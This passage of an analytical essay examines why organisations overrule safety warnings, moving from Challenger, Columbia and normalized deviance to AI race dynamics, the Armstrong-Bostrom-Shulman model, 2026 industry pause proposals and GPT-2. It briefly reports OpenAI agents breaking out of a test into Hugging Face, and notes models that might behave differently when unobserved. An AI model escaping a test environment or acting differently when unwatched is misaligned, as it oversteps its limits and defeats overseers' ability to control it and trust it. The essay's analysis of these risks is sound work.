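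Vaughan uses a second idea, structural secrecy, to explain why senior officials knew so little. Division of labour and hierarchy can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody hides it. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the argument about the seals. He considered it resolved and a matter for his own level, and no launch rule required him to report it. The head of Marshall heard at five in the morning that there had been a concern and it had been settled. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Unlike people in the hidden-profile experiments, who failed to mention what they knew to others in the same room, people here did report upwards, but they passed on the conclusion without the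 doubts.

The opposing view is that managers weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty, and break it when the gain is larger. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), accepts that some cases appear to fit this view. Ford executives, for example, compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with a money value for the lives that a redesign would save. But she cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. The threat of punishment can deter managers who make such calculations, but it will do little to deter those who believe they are following the rules.

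Some accounts of Challenger are less charitable. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Feynman told reporters that NASA had either misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*.

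The documents cannot fully settle whether managers believed the risk was acceptable, since a sincere manager and a cynical one would both have written "acceptable" on the form. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, which suggests he was not knowingly taking an unacceptable risk. Russell's reason for closing the problem is harder to excuse. The two readings may also apply to different parts of the story. Years of treating danger signs as routine explain why Thiokol's recommendation surprised Marshall. But Thiokol's managers abandoned that recommendation within about an hour, in front of an unhappy customer, which looks more like a response to pressure than the result of habit.

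### What 24 safe flights could show

Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the risk based on the flight record alone. Under this rule, if something has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). After 24 flights without a loss, the chance of losing the next one is therefore 1 in 26, or nearly 4 per cent.

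To derive the rule, suppose that each flight has the same unknown chance *f* of failing, that flights do not affect one another, and that before the first flight every value of *f* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Weighting each value of *f* by this probability and taking the average gives

∫ *f*(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*f* ÷ ∫ (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*f* = 1/(*n* + 2),

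where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

None of these assumptions quite fits. Treating every value of *f* as equally likely gives a 1 in 2 chance of disaster on the first flight, which is far too high for a rocket that engineers have tested, so 1 in 26 is probably too high for an ordinary flight. Challenger's flight was unusual, though, because its seals were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The rule also counts a flight that returned with a burnt ring as a plain success.

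Laplace's rule shows how little a short run of successes proves. The managers were right that each safe flight was evidence of safety, but the 24th lowered the estimated chance of failure on the next flight only from 1 in 25 to 1 in 26. NASA would have needed 99,998 safe flights to lower it to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. A short run is weak evidence even without Laplace's starting assumption. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was correct, there was still a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after those flights, still give the engineers' figure a 44 per cent chance of being right.

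Better evidence was available from a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, which found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that a little under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials answered that rockets with people aboard were different and required engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. But the managers disagreed with the engineers' judgment. The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at the manufacturer estimated the failure rate of the shuttle's main engines at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300.

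Feynman also objected to officials taking reassurance from the damage itself. Gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. He compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack.

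### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Foam had also come off on earlier flights that landed safely. Vaughan's preface to the 2015 reissue of her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, discusses the similar decision-making behind the two losses.

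The second accident makes it harder to blame Challenger on a few managers or one badly designed joint. It is also strong evidence against the managers' earlier estimate that the chance of losing a shuttle on any given launch was 1 in 100,000. At that rate, even if NASA had launched a shuttle every day from 1981 to 2003, it would have had only about a 0.3 per cent chance of losing two.

Columbia also shows that explaining this kind of failure does not necessarily prevent another, since Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years when the shuttle was lost. According to Columbia Magazine, the investigation board's findings echoed those on Challenger, and at a NASA lunch afterwards a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again."

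### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They compare Challenger with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They also draw four mechanisms from research on such failures.

Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, and eventually the people urging caution have to prove their case. The paper finds this pressure in the race between leading AI companies and in the rivalry between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, which seems to show that both the model and the tests are sound. As with the shuttle, two dozen harmless releases would reveal little about the next model, and less still if it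 were more capable than any before it, much as Challenger's launch was colder than any earlier one.

Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate parts of a company with different incentives, so a worrying test result may go on file without reaching anyone who can delay a release. Information was lost in a similar way at Three Mile Island, where operators fixed minor faults informally and nobody reported or analysed those faults systematically. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. AI companies likewise write, carry out and enforce most of the safety policies meant to restrain them.

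The comparison is plausible, but three disasters cannot show how often drift leads to one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 risky projects have all four mechanisms, and that nine of those 900 end in disaster, as does one of the other 100. The disaster rate is 1 per cent with or without the mechanisms, but an investigator who studied only the ten disasters would find the mechanisms in nine of them and might blame them. Barkett and colleagues accept this, writing that their cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which they take as evidence that the pattern is general. But if it is common in industries where most organisations never have a catastrophe, finding it in an AI company is a weaker warning than it first appears.

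Shuttle engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring and compare it with a design that allowed none. AI companies often have no such standard, and it may be unclear whether odd behaviour in a model is a fault at all. This could make drift easier, since there is less to drift from, but it also makes drift harder to prove. AI companies are also more aware of the danger than NASA was. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, which an organisation that treated every warning as routine would not have done. However, Barkett and colleagues point to an episode that July in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face after earlier signals had gone unheeded.

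Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could happen whether an organisation was learning or drifting. They propose checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time, which would suggest drift. They do not run this test, though anyone could try it on the published policies. The results might be hard to interpret, because a rival's powerful new model is both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do.

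### Culture is not something to install

A company that accepts this account may decide it needs a better safety culture, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating culture as a tool. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) The paper draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers tend to talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. Kroll and colleagues argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and affects which actions people regard as legitimate. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but it does not cause the junior pilot to do so.

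They give the example of appointing an official critic. Experiments have found that devil's advocates have limited effects when their dissent is not sincere or when others see it as a formality. A critic who lacks independence, information or influence may make a decision look well examined without changing it. The company can then complete this extra safety procedure in full while still coming to treat danger signs as routine.

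Kroll and colleagues reject talk of "existential risk" from hypothetical future systems and prefer to study harm from AI already in use, but their point about dissent does not depend on that view. They conclude that permission to dissent is not enough without protection and a real ability to affect the decision. Before the Challenger launch, for example, Boisjoly was free to object and did so repeatedly. He told the Commission that he had had his say, and that managers had the right to hear an engineer out and then decide. Kroll and colleagues add that much depends on whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive or argues the matter afresh each time, as Thiokol's engineers had to do on the night before the launch.

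## The view that competition makes leaders override what they know

On this view, leaders understand the danger and have not grown used to it, but they go ahead because they expect a less careful rival to build the same thing if they stop. A scientist's warning then changes little, because the leaders already believe it.

### What insiders say

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

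Coxon's remark about OpenAI recalls Yudkowsky in 2001, who knew the argument about Friendly AI but did not really believe he could fail. Only the remark about Anthropic supports the view that competition is to blame. If Coxon is right about both companies, a clearer explanation of the danger might change minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, answered Coxon in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible developers would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". He had signed an employees' letter in July for that reason. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone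 within a decade at more than 10 per cent, also said Coxon was right.

Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The charge fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before he would have received his shares, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But he had been at Anthropic for only about four months, which gave him little time to learn why its leaders act as they do. Marks still works there, and fear of worse rivals is a more flattering motive for his employer than money, though he named both. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could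 approach $2 trillion. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a chief executive fears a reckless rival or wants a successful share sale, because either motive is a reason to want the best model on the market.

OpenAI's leaders have used similar reasoning. In 2023 three of its founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be difficult and risky. They argued that because the benefits were enormous, the cost was falling every year, and more and more groups were trying to build it, even a global surveillance regime might not be enough to stop it. On September 6, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, as The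 Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki, at least, seems to have understood the stakes.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how leaders who fully understand a danger can still create it. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

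A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as there is no disaster. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all.

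Suppose there are two companies, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither company knows how capable either of them is. Both have chosen the same *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. One of them now considers cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Since winning is worth *s* and losing is worth nothing, it gains *sε*.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by *ε*. This matters only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time, so it loses *ε*/2.

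If *s* is above one half, the cut is worth making. If *s* is below one half, the company does better by adding precautions. Both therefore settle at one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Economists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. For any number of teams the same reasoning gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

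and a chance of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*), as long as *μ* is less than *en*. If *μ* is larger, every team takes full precautions.

Suppose a scientist at one of the two companies warns her leaders that their AI has an even chance of causing a disaster. They already know this, because they chose that level of safety. If they take every precaution and the rival changes nothing, their chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent, while the overall chance of disaster falls only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. They might carry on despite her warning because they would lose most of their chance of winning for a small gain in safety.

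The risk depends on how many teams there are, how much they dislike losing to one another, and what they know. With *μ* at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
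| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own AI riskier. The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, because each gains less from beating the others.

The reason knowledge should add to the danger is less obvious. When two fully hostile teams each know only their own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability, since a weak team has to take risks to stay in the race. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages only one third. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leading team cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking it. This means setting its safety equal to its lead, so a smaller lead makes disaster more likely. If the teams' capabilities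 are 0.9 and 0.7, the leading team sets its safety at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

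### A constraint or an excuse?

Leaders who argue that someone worse will build the technology if they don't are making two claims: that someone else will build it, and that whoever does will be worse.

The model gives the first claim some support, depending on how crowded the field is. With full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent with five teams and 75 per cent with four, so one team does little good by leaving. But if one of two teams leaves, the chance falls from 50 per cent to zero, because the other has nobody left to race. By the same arithmetic, people do the most harm by joining a field that is nearly empty. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these researchers sped up the race by rapidly scaling OpenAI's GPT models, and again by starting a "safety-first"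 company that competed on capabilities. If so, they helped create the pressure that they now cite. The essay is, by its own account, not a balanced analysis, and it acknowledges that Anthropic staff have made cogent arguments on the other side.

The model does not account for one of those arguments. Anthropic holds that meaningful safety research requires access to the most advanced AI models, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. In the model, nothing one team learns about safety helps another. But if a leading company publishes safety methods that all its rivals adopt, its presence could lower the risk even when few teams are competing.

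The model does not support the claim that a rival's AI would be more dangerous. When no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities, all of them take the same precautions, and each fears a rival's victory even though the rival's AI would be just as safe as its own. A real leader may have good grounds for thinking the rival's AI would be more dangerous. But that is a factual claim about two projects under the same pressure, and if two companies each believe it of the other, at least one of them is wrong. The belief also raises enmity, which leads both sides to take fewer precautions.

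Competition does not determine every decision. OpenAI went ahead with its August pause although Anthropic saw no need for one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Its role is harder to judge in other cases. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A company might drop such a pledge because it feared being left behind or simply because it disliked the constraint.

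Leaders' willingness to accept a limit that also binds their rivals is better evidence of their motives. Those who continue only because of the competition should welcome such a limit, while those who use the competition as an excuse would probably support the idea in general but object to each specific proposal.

### When rivals can talk to each other

The teams in the model choose their precautions separately and only once, but AI companies can talk to each other. Both companies in the worked example would benefit from a deal to take full precautions. At the equilibrium, each can expect a value of 0.25, which is a 50% chance of winning multiplied by a 50% chance of success. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5.

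Each company would, however, be tempted to break such an agreement. If one keeps to full safety while the other secretly cuts its safety level to about 0.82, the cheating company's expected value rises to 0.54 and the honest company's falls to 0.33. A promise of full safety is therefore of little use if nobody can check it. Armstrong and colleagues discuss such agreements and suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity.

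Real companies may find it easier to cooperate than the model suggests, because they release new AI models every few months and can respond to a broken promise in the next round, at least until one of them builds something that ends the race. They also have some commercial reason to be careful. A reader of *AI arms race*, Armstrong's later post about the model, objected that developers need to make an AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. Nolan reports that executives at both companies similarly say that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better. If so, a company would not always have to trade safety for speed. But customers mostly notice whether a model does what they ask, and cannot easily tell whether it would behave well when nobody was checking, so a company gains little in the market from precautions its customers cannot see.

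### Public agreement and a lawsuit

In September 2026, the leaders of the main American AI companies began to talk publicly about slowing down together. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed.

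Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies, hoping to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

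The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", and they say that a competitive market allows for responsibility. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, slowing down alone is the option that hurts a company most and achieves least. The plaintiffs' argument would be stronger if customers could see how safe a model was and would pay more for a safer one.

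Amodei had foreseen this problem in his essay, where he wrote that it would help for the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman thought that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The suit is only an allegation, and it does not prove that the companies agreed on anything or that any of them slowed down as a result. It does show that leaders who try to slow down together face a legal risk that they would not face by racing. Leaders therefore have some reason to say that the law is an obstacle, though government regulation, which the plaintiffs accept, would avoid the difficulty.

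### The proposal for shared limits

The discussion continued after the suit. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken staff through three proposals for slowing down that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every leading developer to agree on one.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies measure progress by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives the correct word fragments in a text probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its loss is

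−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)/*N*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss (here *e* is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.72, and not enmity). Lower figures mean better predictions. OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In other words, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment rose from about 37 per cent to about 47. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

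Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. In the model, it is unclear whether this would help. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and each knows only its own capability, sharing all information lowers the chance of disaster from 56 per cent to 42 per cent. If their enmity is 1, sharing makes no difference. But companies need information to check each other's promises, and OpenAI shared some first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later.

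Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind, and said that OpenAI had already paused training and testing in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke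 it. Until somebody names a figure, leaders can support such a proposal without giving up much. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, offered to collaborate, and wrote that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, illustrate the first objection. The Rupture Brief reports that both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. The difference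 came from training after the stage that loss measures.

Kaplan's objection to the proposed limit has some independent support, which matters because he is an executive at a rival company and it is reasonable to wonder whether he wants any limit at all. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best of these models. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

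The larger obstacle is checking compliance, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Anthropic therefore cannot compare its figures with OpenAI's, and neither could easily tell if the other had passed a common limit. Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would address the temptation to cheat more directly than a better measure would. By early December the two companies had exchanged data and agreed on the general aim, but not on a limit or who would enforce it.

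An agreement between American companies would also leave out everyone else. In the model, if five hostile teams formed two blocs that each behaved like a single team, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to 50, which is still a terrible risk. When Coxon resigned, he was optimistic about agreements between American companies, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more likely. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

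## The view that leaders are often right to overrule dissent

AI companies employ people to look for dangers, so their leaders hear warnings all the time and could not build anything if they stopped for every one. A thoughtful executive would say that a leader has to judge which warnings justify stopping, and that this sometimes means overruling a sincere and capable scientist.

### What only building can teach

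Shane Legg made part of this case in 2008, before he co-founded DeepMind. He objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a team that put safety before building would probably miss important things and finish too late.

Yudkowsky replied that a builder cannot add safety as a separate part, because making a friendly AI is the same task as making an AI, except that a large share of the possible designs are unacceptable. He also rejected the comparison with rivals, arguing that having little time does not make the problem easier and that being the most careful competitor does not help a team that is still not careful enough.

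Legg answered that his point still held, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and so was unlikely to affect the outcome. Most of the AI researchers he had talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was "nuts". If somebody was going to build a superintelligent machine anyway, Legg preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He therefore wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

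Other readers pointed out how Legg's argument could go wrong. One accepted that a more reckless rival can be a reason to cut some precautions, but warned that people apply the argument with bias. Another thought a builder with a real 1 per cent chance of success should take it if disaster was otherwise nearly certain, but asked how the builder knew the 1 per cent was not wishful thinking. A leader who uses the argument to overrule a scientist needs to answer that question.

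OpenAI later gave a reason for building first that does not depend on rivals. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that what seems right in theory often turns out differently in practice, so it is safer to release weaker systems and learn from them than to have "one shot to get it right" with a powerful one. Gradual release also gives governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI adds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Its *Built for broad benefit* says that the company will need AI systems to work on alignment alongside its researchers. If so, halting development would also halt some of the safety research.

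OpenAI's experience offers some support for this view. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that, over two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, misuse often differed from what the company had feared most. If its leaders had delayed access to prepare for the misuse they feared, they might have prepared for the wrong problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. Staff noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access, wrote new tests based on them, and then restored some access.

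These accounts come from OpenAI, which profits from the policy they describe. The newer example only partly supports the company's general claim, because OpenAI found those failures by letting some of its staff use the model under supervision, not by selling it. A leader could accept that some faults appear only in use and still agree with a scientist who wants to delay a public release.

OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that if AI improves gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative responded that gradual release works best when a company releases models very often with only small changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a good deal from earlier ones.

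People can also learn only from failures they survive. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it. OpenAI partly accepts this, having written in its earlier plan that the balance between the benefits and harms of release could shift, and that it would then change course significantly. It did not say how anyone would know that the balance had shifted, and a worried scientist and a chief executive are likely to disagree about that.

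### Scientists on both sides

When scientists disagree, a leader has to overrule some of them. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago warned the US government against using the atomic bomb on Japan without notice. Their paper, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations.

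The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust countries needed to agree on a ban. Even if no agreement was possible, the report favored waiting, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race, and the United States would do better to extend its lead first. It said other countries might overcome that lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the attacks on Japan.

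After Franck and colleagues sent their report to Washington, the government asked a panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, for its collective view, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016). The panel's reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), reported that scientists' opinions were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration. Others thought using the bomb at once would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. The panel leaned towards the second view. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand. On June 21 the Interim Committee,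 which advised the government on the bomb, sided with the panel, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Either choice would have gone against distinguished scientists who knew the project well. They disagreed about how foreign governments would react and about whether ending the war or preventing an arms race mattered more, and physics could not settle those questions. Compton and colleagues wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in such problems, and Franck and colleagues did not presume to speak with authority on them either. An executive could similarly argue that an AI researcher who knows better than anyone how a model behaves has no special knowledge of what rivals or governments will do if the company stops.

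However, the leaders of 1945 probably did not weigh the dissent properly. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ever saw the Franck Report, and the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. The panel also concentrated on whether a demonstration would end the war, while Franck and his colleagues had wanted one mainly for its effect on the years after the war. A second opinion does little to justify overruling dissenters if it doesn't address their main argument.

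### Alarms that came to nothing

The Manhattan Project also produced a famous false alarm. The physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and burn up the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he took the problem to Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, and to other physicists. They concluded that the reaction would not happen.

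Three of the project's scientists set out the reasoning in a 1946 report. Such a fire could spread only if nitrogen nuclei fusing in the heated air released energy faster than the air lost it. The scientists calculated that the air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, even on assumptions they had chosen to exaggerate the danger. Reaching the necessary temperature would in any case take a bomb far larger than any then under consideration, according to the summary in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The scientists still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

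An executive can fairly cite the physicists' fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere as evidence that a frightening possibility is not enough to stop a project. But the physicists set the fear aside only after doing a calculation, which they could do because they understood the main forces involved. Nobody can yet calculate in the same way whether an AI system will have good goals. Leaders who dismiss a warning about those goals because the atmosphere did not catch fire are adopting the physicists' conclusion without a calculation to support it.

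In AI, the usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), the company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

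OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. By August, more than five other groups had replicated the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, so withholding it no longer prevented others from having it. In November, the company released the largest version and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version.

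The caution may still have been worthwhile. For most of those nine months few people had the full model, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February. Researchers working with OpenAI found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and the company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Even an unnecessary delay can be useful practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.

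By 2025 OpenAI viewed its own decision less favourably. It described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which it traced to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had taken part in the decision and disagreed. Nolan reported him as saying that the belief had played no part, that OpenAI had shared lessons at each stage, and that many security experts had thanked it. He thought the new account created a burden of proof under which a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acted, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden the night before the Challenger launch.

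### Why a leader discounts a cautious adviser

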